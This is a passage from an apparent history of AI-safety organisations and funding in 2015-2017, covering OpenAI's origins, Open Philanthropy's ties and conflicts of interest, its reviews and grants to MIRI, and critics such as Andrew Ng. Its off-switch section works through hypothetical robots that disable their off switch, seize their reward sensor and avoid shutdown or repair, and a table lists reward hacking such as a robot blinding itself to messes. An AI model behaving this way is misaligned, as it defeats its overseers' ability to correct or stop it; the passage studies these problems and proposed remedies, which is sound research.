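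DeepMind's founders had believed the same about themselves in 2010. Each group thought it could be trusted with the technology, and Musk, at least, did not trust DeepMind. By the same reasoning, a third group could have distrusted both and started another laboratory. In 2013 Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had used a model of an AI race to predict that more teams would mean more danger. Altman did not consider this in his May email. He had concluded that nobody could stop AI. People might still have been able to slow it down, though, and a new competitor could make that harder.

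The disagreement therefore depends largely on what would have happened without OpenAI. If Google was going to build general AI carelessly and at about the same time anyway, a more careful rival could help, provided it was strong enough to lead or to influence the leader. If Google would otherwise have had no serious competitor, a rival could take away whatever time Google had for testing. In 2015 nobody could know which was true. Alexander, who had spoken to people in the field, had the impression that several teams were already racing. He guessed that OpenAI was an act of desperation by people who thought they had to get ahead before they could take the time to be careful.

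In November 2015 Brockman wrote that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group that would collaborate widely and talk about humanity winning, whichever company was ahead. But on 19 February 2016 Musk told the others that DeepMind's chance of creating a general AI would probably rise above 10 per cent within two or three years, and that OpenAI needed "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result in six to nine months. Sutskever replied that nobody could build such a system yet because the key ideas were missing. Two days later, Brockman asked how much to offer new recruits. Musk told him to go higher, because they would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

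## How people, advice and influence moved between the organisations

The older organisations hired from one another, while OpenAI competed with Google and Facebook for researchers. Nobody was in charge of all the organisations, and they coordinated mainly through people who worked for more than one of them, advised several, or met at the same events. Open Philanthropy's ties are the best documented because it published many of them.

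### Staff moves

At the start of 2015 only six people spent more than half their time on Open Philanthropy, according to its *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*. One of them, the philosopher Nick Beckstead, was a new recruit who had worked at FHI. The team roughly doubled that year, and the newcomers included Luke Muehlhauser from MIRI and Daniel Dewey from FHI. About a quarter of the staff had therefore come from MIRI or FHI, both of which Open Philanthropy might fund.

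Muehlhauser announced in May that he was leaving MIRI for a research post at GiveWell, which then ran Open Philanthropy jointly with Good Ventures. He had been reluctant to give up research when he became MIRI's head. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2015) promised to keep supporting MIRI "both financially and as a close advisor". He also planned to teach his successor, Nate Soares, everything he had learned about running a research institute. In *MIRI's New Executive Director*, Krakovna (2015) congratulated both men on behalf of FLI and said it had enjoyed working with Muehlhauser.

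Three years after defending his institute against Karnofsky's criticism, Muehlhauser joined the organisation Karnofsky had co-founded. He later led its grantmaking on AI governance and policy, according to his staff profile at Open Philanthropy.

Dewey had even more connections, having worked with MIRI, FHI and FLI. In 2015 Open Philanthropy hired him on contract to survey the field of AI risk, and then made him its programme officer for the subject. He knew the field unusually well, but he was also advising on grants to people he had worked with.

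### Overlapping boards

Jaan Tallinn, Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom each linked several organisations, in different ways:

- Tallinn did so as a founder and donor. He co-founded CSER and FLI, gave money to MIRI, and paid for the Puerto Rico conference.
- Russell did so mainly as an adviser. He sat on the advisory boards of CSER and FLI, and in the summer of 2015 he also became a research adviser to MIRI. He received a grant from FLI that year and a much larger one from Open Philanthropy in 2016.
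- Bostrom ran FHI, led the Oxford–Cambridge centre that FLI funded, and may also have advised DeepMind.

These roles did not carry equal influence. A founder who also funds an organisation can decide whether it exists, while an adviser may do little more than lend a name. FLI's scientific advisory board, for example, included two actors. Russell's seats show that he was willing to be associated with three organisations, but not how often any of them asked for his opinion or followed it.

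### Shared events

The same speakers appeared together repeatedly in 2015. On 29 June, Russell, Tallinn, Ilya Sutskever and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan spoke at a dinner FLI held in San Francisco to reach the media. The photograph that Conn published shows FLI's five founders with Bostrom, Soares and Katja Grace of AI Impacts, among others.

A month later, many of them met again at Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference, held at Google's campus in Mountain View from 31 July to 2 August, according to NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Musk, Russell, Soares and Bostrom discussed AI on a panel. Two of Musk's fellow panellists had just won some of his money through grants that FLI announced on 1 July, and the third headed an institute where another winner worked. Krakovna and Anthony Aguirre, both FLI founders, also spoke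 at the conference, and Tallinn spoke at a second one in Oxford in August.

Other events were for people outside the movement. In September FLI and CSER organised a discussion at Policy Exchange, a London think tank, where Russell, Bostrom, Shanahan, Huw Price and Michael Osborne spoke about AI safety. Conn says the audience included many members of parliament. On 7 October Tegmark and Bostrom spoke about AI at a United Nations event in New York.

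Krakovna also organised two dinners in the San Francisco Bay Area so that machine-learning researchers and winners of FLI grants could get to know each other and discuss promising research. Russell answered questions at one of them. In December she, Conn and Richard Mallah of FLI helped organise a symposium on the social effects of machine learning at NIPS, one of the field's leading conferences. These meetings were less prominent than the panel with Musk but probably more useful for building a research field, because they reached people who could do the research. Conn does not say whether they led to any joint projects.

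### Recruitment

The organisations also drew recruits from the same sources. One was 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do the most good with their careers and became a full-time organisation in 2012. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), with its student programme, SPARC, was another. Effective Altruism Global included workshops on choosing a career.

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky credited the growth of effective altruism with bringing GiveWell and Open Philanthropy more attention, more donors and "strong employee candidates". He didn't say how many of these candidates had come through 80,000 Hours or CFAR. By then Open Philanthropy was also funding the effective altruism community, from which it recruited, to help it grow. Beckstead was in charge of that work.

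Jacob Steinhardt, the Stanford researcher who had applied for SPARC's grant from FLI, connected several of these organisations. By April 2017 he was also one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers on AI safety, and he linked the funder to mainstream machine-learning research.

### The ties behind one grant

When Open Philanthropy contributed to FLI's 2015 competition, it published a relationship disclosure, a statement of the personal and professional ties between its staff and the people involved. GiveWell explained that many people in effective altruism knew each other socially or through work. The main connections were these:

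| Applicant or organiser | Staff at GiveWell or Open Philanthropy | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Dewey of FHI, who helped FLI run the competition | Nick Beckstead | Friends and former colleagues |
| Five applicants who worked at FHI or were associated with it, then or earlier | Nick Beckstead | He had worked at FHI, was still a research associate there and knew many of its staff socially |
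| Centre for Effective Altruism (two proposals) | Nick Beckstead | He was a trustee |
| MIRI (two proposals) | Luke Muehlhauser | He was its former head |
| Nate Soares, head of MIRI | Helen Toner and Ben Hoffman | They shared a house with him |
| One unnamed applicant | Several staff | A friend of theirs and a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| One unnamed applicant | GiveWell as a whole | A long-time donor |

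Beckstead appears in three of the seven rows, and he took part in decisions about the grant. If nobody is counted twice, the table covers 11 proposals. That is a small share of the nearly 300 that FLI received but would be a large share of the 37 that won. The disclosure does not make clear how many of the 11 won.

GiveWell listed only its own staff's ties, so the table leaves out connections between FLI and the applicants. Dewey was a research fellow at FHI while he helped run the competition, a connection that may have mattered more than the shared house. FHI's researchers won $1.8 million, according to Sandberg. That was about a quarter of the total. Outside experts and a panel judged the proposals, so Dewey did not necessarily influence the result, but an applicant from elsewhere could reasonably have wanted to know about his FHI post.

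### Speed and trust

Karnofsky thought such connections were an advantage. He worried that a funder could easily do harm in this field, for example by encouraging alarming press coverage that led to premature regulation and turned AI researchers against the subject. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he argued that one of the best ways to avoid such mistakes was to be closely connected both to leading AI researchers and to the people who had thought most about the risks. He cited Dewey's history at FHI, FLI and MIRI as an example of what made Open Philanthropy well placed.

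During FLI's 2015 grant competition, Open Philanthropy's technical advisers heard applicants' complaints about the process. Howie Lempel passed these on to FLI, and he believed that FLI made most of the changes he requested to its communications. Applicants might have been slower to complain to FLI directly, since it was deciding whether to fund them.

Familiarity also made later grants quicker to arrange. After the competition, Open Philanthropy kept in touch with FLI about its finances, and in March 2016 it gave FLI $100,000 for its general work. It knew FLI well enough to raise specific doubts about a planned news service and a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute — General Support* adds that FLI would probably have raised most or all of the money anyway, from donors with similar values. This did not worry Open Philanthropy much,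 but it suggests that the grant increased FLI's budget by less than $100,000.

### Conflicts of interest and like-minded review

The same connections made it harder to get an independent opinion. Karnofsky admitted that his organisation might be in an "echo chamber", with its closest advisers and the effective altruism movement reinforcing its belief that AI risk was important, but he didn't think this was a fatal problem.

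Karnofsky went from being MIRI's best-known critic to funding work on AI risk. In the 2016 essay that Open Philanthropy published, he called his changing social circle a "relatively minor" cause. He shared a house with Beckstead and had heard some people's views through him, but he gave more weight to the favourable reception of *Superintelligence* and to the Puerto Rico conference. People are poor judges of what has influenced them, but the dates partly support his account, because he had known people in this community since 2007 and had remained sceptical for years. But he saw more of them after he moved to San Francisco in 2013, which is also when he began to change his mind.

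His new view of expertise may have mattered more than his friendships. In 2012 he had taken the lack of expert support as a sign that MIRI's arguments were weak. By 2016 he had concluded that no academic field was expert in the risks of advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He now considered effective altruism the most likely place to find people informed about such unusual questions. If he was right, it made sense to ask insiders, but the people best qualified to check the case for AI risk were often those who had made it.

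By May 2016 Open Philanthropy had asked to talk to 35 AI researchers it did not already know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and had spoken to 25 of them. Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. However, a few prominent researchers who he thought might be highly sceptical had declined to talk, so the sample probably understates the opposition.

Open Philanthropy had MIRI's former head on its staff in 2016, but when it gave MIRI $500,000 that year, it publicly stated "strong reservations" about MIRI's research.

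Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, left the conference at Google worried that effective altruism was turning from global poverty to AI. He argued, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), that white men from the technology industry dominated the movement and skewed its priorities. He thought that its computer scientists had convinced each other. Several effective altruists replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that the movement should take his criticisms seriously, but that it had always challenged received wisdom. That is a fair description of its history, but it doesn't rule out that the movement was too easy on its own beliefs.

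### Joint planning or acquaintance

Many of these connections show only that people knew one another. Joint planning needs stronger evidence, such as two organisations putting money, staff or their names into the same project. FLI and Open Philanthropy did this when they worked out grant budgets together, as did FLI and CSER when they organised the Policy Exchange event. It is less certain that MIRI coordinated with the others when it decided in 2014 to leave most publicity to them. FLI described the division of work in much the same way, but MIRI may simply have adapted to what the others were already doing.

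The panel at Google, the house Soares shared and Sutskever's appearance at FLI's June dinner are evidence that people in these organisations knew one another. Five days before the dinner, Altman had sent Musk his plan for OpenAI, which Sutskever would help to found. The founders' published emails do not show that FLI had a part in creating OpenAI, although Musk advised FLI and was about to fund its grants.

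Much of the advice that passed between these people has no public record. Open Philanthropy did not release the rejected proposals or notes of its conversations with applicants, and it kept the 25 researchers' views anonymous. It also let FLI and MIRI review what it wrote about them before publication. Its disclosures are still unusually frank, which may make it look more entangled than organisations that published less. They show that Beckstead had ties to FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism and took part in decisions about the grant, but not what he told his colleagues about those applicants or whether he stepped aside when their proposals came up.

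## 2016: a new main funder and a dispute over which research to do

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that it planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. Musk, the largest donor of 2015, was by then putting his time and much of his money into OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on the same scale. A few people at Open Philanthropy therefore had great influence over which kinds of safety research grew. That August they made a large grant to Stuart Russell and a much smaller one to MIRI. They doubted that MIRI's mathematical research would help.

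### Three tests for a cause

Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little other people are doing about it) and tractability (whether more money would achieve anything). Karnofsky rated AI risk extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and reasonable on tractability.

The case for importance rested on what Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called "transformative AI". He meant AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Any of these would probably qualify:

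- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that causes such a change.
- AI that could do the jobs that most full-time workers had in 2016, or that earned more than half the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- Surveillance, weapons or other technology based on AI that is itself the main cause of such a change.

Karnofsky wanted a broader term than "superintelligence" or "AGI", which both imply ability in almost every field. His argument did not depend on Bostrom's all-round superintelligence, because a system that could read scientific papers and design experiments might transform the world even if it were poor at most other things.

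He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1 per cent. The best survey he knew of, from 2014, implied a 10 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2024 using the median answer, or by 2034 using the mean. He gave the survey little weight because he thought the experts had answered without much thought.

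Karnofsky relied more on long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young AI researchers whom he described as close friends. With three others, they listed the kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not, and considered what it would take to close each gap. No gap clearly required many major breakthroughs, and the group's combined view pointed to a probability of at least 10 per cent. Karnofsky wrote that a longer and more varied list would have lowered his estimate considerably. Readers could not check the list because the group had not published it. He also admitted that his friends were not a representative sample.

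In 2012 Karnofsky had rejected appeals to tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, but he insisted that this was different. He said 10 per cent not merely because he couldn't rule something out, since he would have put the chance of meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5 per cent or less.

Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm. He worried mainly about misuse, for example by an authoritarian government, and about accidents in which a powerful system pursued a goal its designers had specified badly. He thought that a catastrophic accident was unlikely, since people would take precautions, but that the stakes were high enough for the risk to matter.

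On neglectedness, he noted that few people at the organisations working on AI risk had much experience of mainstream AI research, while academic AI researchers had little career incentive to study the risks. His main doubt had long been about tractability, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and work done in 2016 might be useless by then. He now thought this objection was much weaker if the technology arrived within 20 years, and his advisers had shown him technical problems that researchers could start on immediately.

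Besides the alarming press coverage he already feared, he thought Open Philanthropy's money could do harm in two ways. People it paid to study the misuse of AI would have an incentive to draw attention to the problem, which could bring regulation too early. He thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably slow down useful technology or drive research abroad. Funding research that leading AI scientists thought pointless could also discredit the whole subject, a worry that was particularly relevant to MIRI.

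In 2016, Open Philanthropy committed mainly senior staff time. Few projects were ready to fund, and Karnofsky wanted to prepare for larger grants later.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In 2012, Karnofsky advised donors against supporting MIRI. His fullest account of how his views changed is *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016). He had assumed that experts ignored MIRI because they had good counterarguments, probably involving his own distinction between tools and agents.

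After moving to San Francisco, he met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that most of their colleagues were uninterested in MIRI's subject, or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reason to dismiss it. By June 2014 he guessed that the neglect was unjustified.

The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* surprised Karnofsky more than anything else. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought it made much the same arguments as MIRI, only more clearly, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or attack it. Instead, Russell agreed that the problem was real, and the book's critics did not persuade Karnofsky. He saw none of the AI researchers who criticised it use the distinction between tools and agents. The reports he received from Puerto Rico convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

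He also learned more about the technology. With reinforcement learning, it may be easier to build an agent than a tool, and deep learning tends to produce systems whose workings are hard to inspect. In 2012 he had thought both unlikely. This is a stronger reason for changing his mind than the reception of a book, because it concerns how AI works, and it brought him much closer to what Yudkowsky had told him that year.

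His organisation's reasoning about experts was weaker. In Open Philanthropy's preliminary report on AI risk, Karnofsky and his colleagues considered how to interpret the many signatures from AI scientists on FLI's open letter. They saw reason for concern if the signatories wanted research on losing control of advanced AI, and also if they had signed without thinking about it, because then the people best placed to examine the question had not done so. On this reasoning, a signature counted in favour of working on AI risk whatever the signatory believed.

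Once Karnofsky accepted that the risk was real, he worried that he was too late. The publicity and Musk's $10 million might have convinced so many others of the risk that the subject was no longer neglected. The FLI competition, Daniel Dewey's survey of the field and Karnofsky's own shorter estimate of the time left persuaded him that there was still plenty to do.

### New centres at Berkeley and Cambridge

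Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016 with the $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. His colleagues included the roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, and Bart Selman at Cornell. Russell believed AI researchers had made a basic mistake in building machines to pursue fixed objectives. He wanted machines that were uncertain about what people value and learned this from what people do. The centre was close to what Karnofsky had asked for, with established AI researchers leading the work on safety.

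The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened at Cambridge that October, with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust over ten years. Huw Price, a co-founder of CSER, was its academic director, and the philosopher Stephen Cave ran it as executive director. Bostrom led the work at its partner in Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London, and Russell at Berkeley. Its researchers studied present-day questions of law and ethics as well as the long-term future of AI.

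The Cambridge centre involved familiar people but had a new funder, the Leverhulme Trust. The trust funds research across British universities and was not part of the effective altruism movement, so its grant is better evidence that the subject had become academically respectable than another gift from Tallinn or Musk would have been.

### The problem of the off switch

MIRI worked on questions that can seem trivial but are hard to answer precisely, such as how to build a machine that lets people switch it off.

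Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot scores 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if someone switches it off first. There is a 30 per cent chance that someone will. The robot can disable the switch, at a cost of 1 point in lost time. Its expected scores are:

leave the switch alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

disable the switch: 10 − 1 = 9

A robot that maximises its expected score will disable the off switch. This follows from the scoring alone, without any built-in fear of death. In his May essay, Karnofsky described a similar case, in which a reinforcement learning system could take over the sensor that reports its reward, set it permanently to the maximum, and then avoid being shut down or repaired. He called this a formally correct solution to the problem its designers had set. A system might not find this solution until it knew a great deal about the world, so it could pass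 every test before then.

The obvious remedy is to award points for being switched off, but the number has to be exactly right. With 5 points, leaving the switch alone is worth 8.5, and the robot still disables it. With 15, the robot does best by getting someone to switch it off. Stuart Armstrong of FHI proposed a rule called "utility indifference", which in this example is:

points for being switched off = expected score if nobody presses the switch

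The robot now gets 10 points either way and gains nothing by disabling the switch or provoking someone to press it. But suppose the switch breaks, and repairing it would take 1 point off the robot's score. The robot scores 9 if it repairs the switch and 10 if it doesn't, so it leaves the switch broken. It also has no reason to make sure that any new program it writes will obey the switch.

In an appendix to Soares's reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), Yudkowsky said that Armstrong's original proposal "completely failed to work" but was still a lot of progress. He thought that most of the benefit came from stating a problem so clearly that future students could see it was unsolved. He thought researchers would then solve it for a machine with unlimited computing power, and only much later for the kind of machine learning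 that people actually used.

Russell's group published a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game* that November. In the paper, a robot is uncertain whether its plan is good for people. Suppose it gives the plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to them and a 40 per cent chance of being worth minus 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. Waiting for a person who knows which is true and will stop a bad plan is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average, so the robot does not disable its off switch. The reason for waiting disappears if the robot becomes certain about the plan, and it weakens if the person often makes mistakes. The approach is promising for machines that remain uncertain, but designers still have to give them the right kind of uncertainty.

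### MIRI's case for theory first

The off-switch problem was part of a wider programme of mathematical research that MIRI had set out in 2014 and called "agent foundations". It studied how an idealised agent should reason, make decisions and remain correctable. Soares described the method as imagining that you had practically unlimited computing power, such as a computer the size of Jupiter, and looking for the steps in designing a safe AI that nobody would know how to carry out even then.

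Much of MIRI's recent work was on one such step, reasoning under "logical uncertainty". Ordinary probability theory deals with uncertainty caused by missing information, such as uncertainty about tomorrow's weather. But calculation alone determines the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π, so the standard theory puts the probability that it is 7 at either 0 or 1. Someone who cannot do the calculation would more sensibly say 1 in 10. An AI would face the same difficulty whenever it had to predict what a complicated program would do, including a new version of itself.

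Soares expected real AI systems to rely on heuristics, quick methods that usually work, rather than on proving theorems. But he argued that a heuristic will probably fail if it approximates a method that fails even in theory. He also thought that MIRI could do the most good by working on problems that didn't fit any existing branch of computer science, since other people would eventually work on the rest.

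Soares traced most of the disagreement with Open Philanthropy's advisers to two questions. One was how hard it would be to make a smarter-than-human AI safe without a good theory of how it reasons, which Soares thought much harder than they did. The other was whether basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI people built first, and he was more hopeful about that than they were. MIRI's programme depended on both answers, because engineers wouldn't need its work if they could make AI safe without the theory, and couldn't use it if they built a kind of AI that the theory didn't fit.

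### Five problems with a cleaning robot

In June 2016 six researchers published a very different agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. MIRI (2016) lists them as Amodei and John Schulman of OpenAI, Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and Steinhardt of Stanford. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. Their main example was a robot that cleans an office:

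| Problem | How the robot goes wrong | One possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster | Penalise it for changing its surroundings unnecessarily |
| Reward hacking | It covers up a mess, or turns off its own vision so that it sees none | Build in deliberate weaknesses and watch whether it exploits them |
| Scalable oversight | It throws out a mobile phone someone has mislaid, because it can't ask about every object | Train it to learn from occasional human judgements |
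| Safe exploration | It tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket | Let it experiment in a simulation first |
| Distributional shift | It uses habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | Teach it to recognise unfamiliar situations and act cautiously |

Side effects and reward hacking occur because the designers gave the robot the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem even when the designers know the right objective, because checking the robot's work takes a lot of time and effort. Of the remaining two problems, one comes from learning by trial and error, and the other from training the robot in a place unlike the one where it will work.

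Researchers could test these remedies on small programs and then on larger ones, and they didn't have to believe in superintelligence to find the work useful. This made the paper much easier for university departments to take up than MIRI's agenda. But the remedies were far from complete. A robot penalised for any change to its surroundings might stop other people from moving the furniture. A successful experiment also shows only that a method works on the systems tested, and MIRI was chiefly worried about more capable systems that could behave well until they had a chance to misbehave.

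The two sides overlapped somewhat. In May, MIRI had announced a second research agenda, on machine learning, and Christiano had worked with MIRI on some of its earlier mathematics.

### The review of MIRI's papers

Before deciding how much to give MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked it for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Four were on logical uncertainty and one on systems that reason about systems like themselves. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, to see what an additional researcher might contribute, so the selection may have left out some of MIRI's strongest work.

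Seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the work anonymously. Four of Open Philanthropy's advisers also reviewed it: Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda might make AI safer. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed the fifth result, on "logical induction", which was still confidential and had not yet been written up.

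The most admired paper in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) was by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. They had written software that could support reasoning about a proof checker that checks proofs about another proof checker, and so on to any chosen depth. The outside reviewer called the results an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried the method on a program that updates itself. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers was impressed by the logic but felt "really unexcited" about the paper as safety research, because the adviser expected advanced AI to rely on heuristics.

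The reviewers were less impressed by *Inductive Coherence*, a method for giving mathematical statements probabilities that improve as a computer keeps calculating. One professor pointed out that the calculation would take an enormously long time, and suspected that someone who had to stop it early could never tell how far the current estimate was from the final one. An adviser objected that the method guaranteed only what a system would eventually believe, whereas safety depends on what it does after limited thought. The method would even allow a system to be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it corrected itself later. This adviser preferred research such as double Q-learning, which fixes a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its options are.

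A reviewer of a third paper, on making predictions when the results arrive after long delays, found gaps in its main proof, and MIRI later posted clarifications. Soares agreed that neither this paper nor *Inductive Coherence* was particularly compelling on its own. *Inductive Coherence* described how to respect the logical relations between statements, while the third paper described how to learn from patterns in them. The simplest ways of doing each had turned out to be incompatible, and trying to combine them had led to logical induction.

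Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Karnofsky gave the subject such a high priority mainly because he thought transformative AI was possible within that time.

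All four advisers had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so Open Philanthropy was asking people with one research agenda to judge another. The outside academics had no such stake, but Open Philanthropy used them mainly to assess MIRI's progress and relied on its advisers and Dewey to decide whether the work mattered for safety. The verdict on relevance was therefore less independent than one would expect from the number of reviewers, though that doesn't mean it was unfair. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic of the four about MIRI.

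MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, Open Philanthropy could learn little about MIRI's progress from the review. But a donor can hardly rely on work that only the researchers who did it can appreciate, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative way to check.

### From $500,000 to $3.75 million

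Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It thought it could justify any amount between zero and that sum, and settled on $500,000 for one year. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the grant to August 2016. It was still the largest grant MIRI had ever received, and about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget.

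Open Philanthropy gave MIRI anything at all mainly because it had doubts about the review. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, and it was hard to find anyone clearly qualified to judge its work. Open Philanthropy also wanted to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem early and in detail, to increase the number and variety of researchers in the field, and to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. But it believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" way of communicating had made some AI researchers reluctant to work on safety.

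MIRI announced the grant on 6 September and acknowledged that the reviews were "generally negative". Soares considered most of the criticisms reasonable and thought the ones he disputed would take a longer conversation to settle. He was also more confident than the reviewers that the two weaker papers had been worth writing, because of the result they led to.

MIRI published *Logical Induction* that month. The method treats probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements. If a bet is certain to pay $1 once someone proves the statement, a trader can profit by repeatedly buying it at 10 cents. MIRI's researchers showed how to compute prices that no efficient trading strategy could exploit for unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss. These prices settle on sensible values for many statements long before anyone proves them, but the algorithm is far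 too slow to use.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3,750,000 over three years. This was two and a half times as much per year as before, and about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) emphasises the main reason for the grant, a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's research. By then it had also made several more grants in the field, including one to OpenAI, and was less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement.

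One reviewer's opinion is a weak basis for such an increase, especially as Open Philanthropy had been looking for such a person. The more people a funder asks, the more likely it is to find an enthusiast, even for poor work. Open Philanthropy did not claim that the dispute was over. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical, but it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder willing to back long shots could reasonably fund such work without expecting it to succeed. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists another grant to MIRI in February 2019, of $2,652,500 over two years.

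### Agent foundations ten years later

MIRI no longer expects to finish its theory in time. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI researchers still understand their systems about as well as alchemists understood chemistry, and they call for an international halt to developing superintelligence. MIRI now works mostly on policy and public communication.

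Most machine-learning researchers who work on safety study the systems that companies build. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy called for proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research in 21 areas. Most involved experiments on language models and other trained systems, with a small part for theory. The advisers of 2016 had expected agent foundations to help least if advanced AI came from deep learning, and the most capable AI systems of 2026 are built with it. That is evidence for the advisers' view of whether MIRI's work was relevant, but it doesn't settle whether anyone can make a smarter-than-human AI safe without the kind of theory MIRI was looking for.

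## Objections from AI researchers and social critics, 2015–2017

MIRI and Open Philanthropy's advisers disagreed about which research would make advanced AI safe. Other critics doubted that anyone should be working on superintelligence risk at all. Between 2015 and 2017 they argued that the danger was too remote, that most experts did not fear it, that focusing on it distracted people from the harm AI was already doing, and that alarming talk would damage the field.

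### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. Karnofsky noted that Dario Amodei worked at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory while advising Open Philanthropy. People at the same company therefore disagreed about the risk.

In a February 2015 interview, reproduced in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a journalist asked Ng about the warnings from Musk and Hawking. Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, and pollution there might then kill many of them, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet.

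Ng's reasons were mainly technical. Most of the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a program learns to match inputs to outputs from human-labelled examples. Ng told Fortune (2015) that this was a very narrow form of learning. People also learn just by looking at the world, which computers could do only in rudimentary ways. Translation programs had processed nearly all the text available in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. Ng concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

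Ng also wrote, in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, that fear of superintelligence was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom", when the real problem was that AI would put people out of work. In March 2016 he told a conference that he had no objection to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one, according to Fortune (2016).

Stuart Russell answered the comparison in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. He agreed that human-level AI was still far away. No machine could invent a useful new concept such as "electron", or plan its day in steps as large as "write slides for tomorrow's lecture". But he argued that the time to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive:

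start now if: time needed to find a solution ≥ time until the danger arrives

Stuart Russell argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2066, nobody would call it too soon to prepare. Andrew Ng had compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell thought this was the wrong comparison, because people were already putting enormous resources into making AI more capable. He thought the situation was more like planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

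Russell's rule is sound, but it only partly answers Ng, who had said he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but in 2015 nobody knew how a human-level AI would work, so early research might solve the wrong problem. Russell's better answer was his research on the off switch, which showed that people could at least state the problem precisely and solve simple versions of it. That research grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, a way for a program to infer what someone wants from what they do. Russell and Ng had written an early paper on it in 2000.

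Ng's argument was weakest on timing. He said dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, but also wrote that nobody could predict when the next breakthrough would come. If nobody could, he had little basis for thinking the danger was centuries off.

### Etzioni's poll

Both sides claimed expert support. In May 2015 Scott Alexander published *AI Researchers On AI Risk* on Slate Star Codex, listing eminent researchers who had expressed concern. He was replying to the writer Ramez Naam, who had listed researchers who had not. Such lists show that respected scientists held each view, but not how many did.

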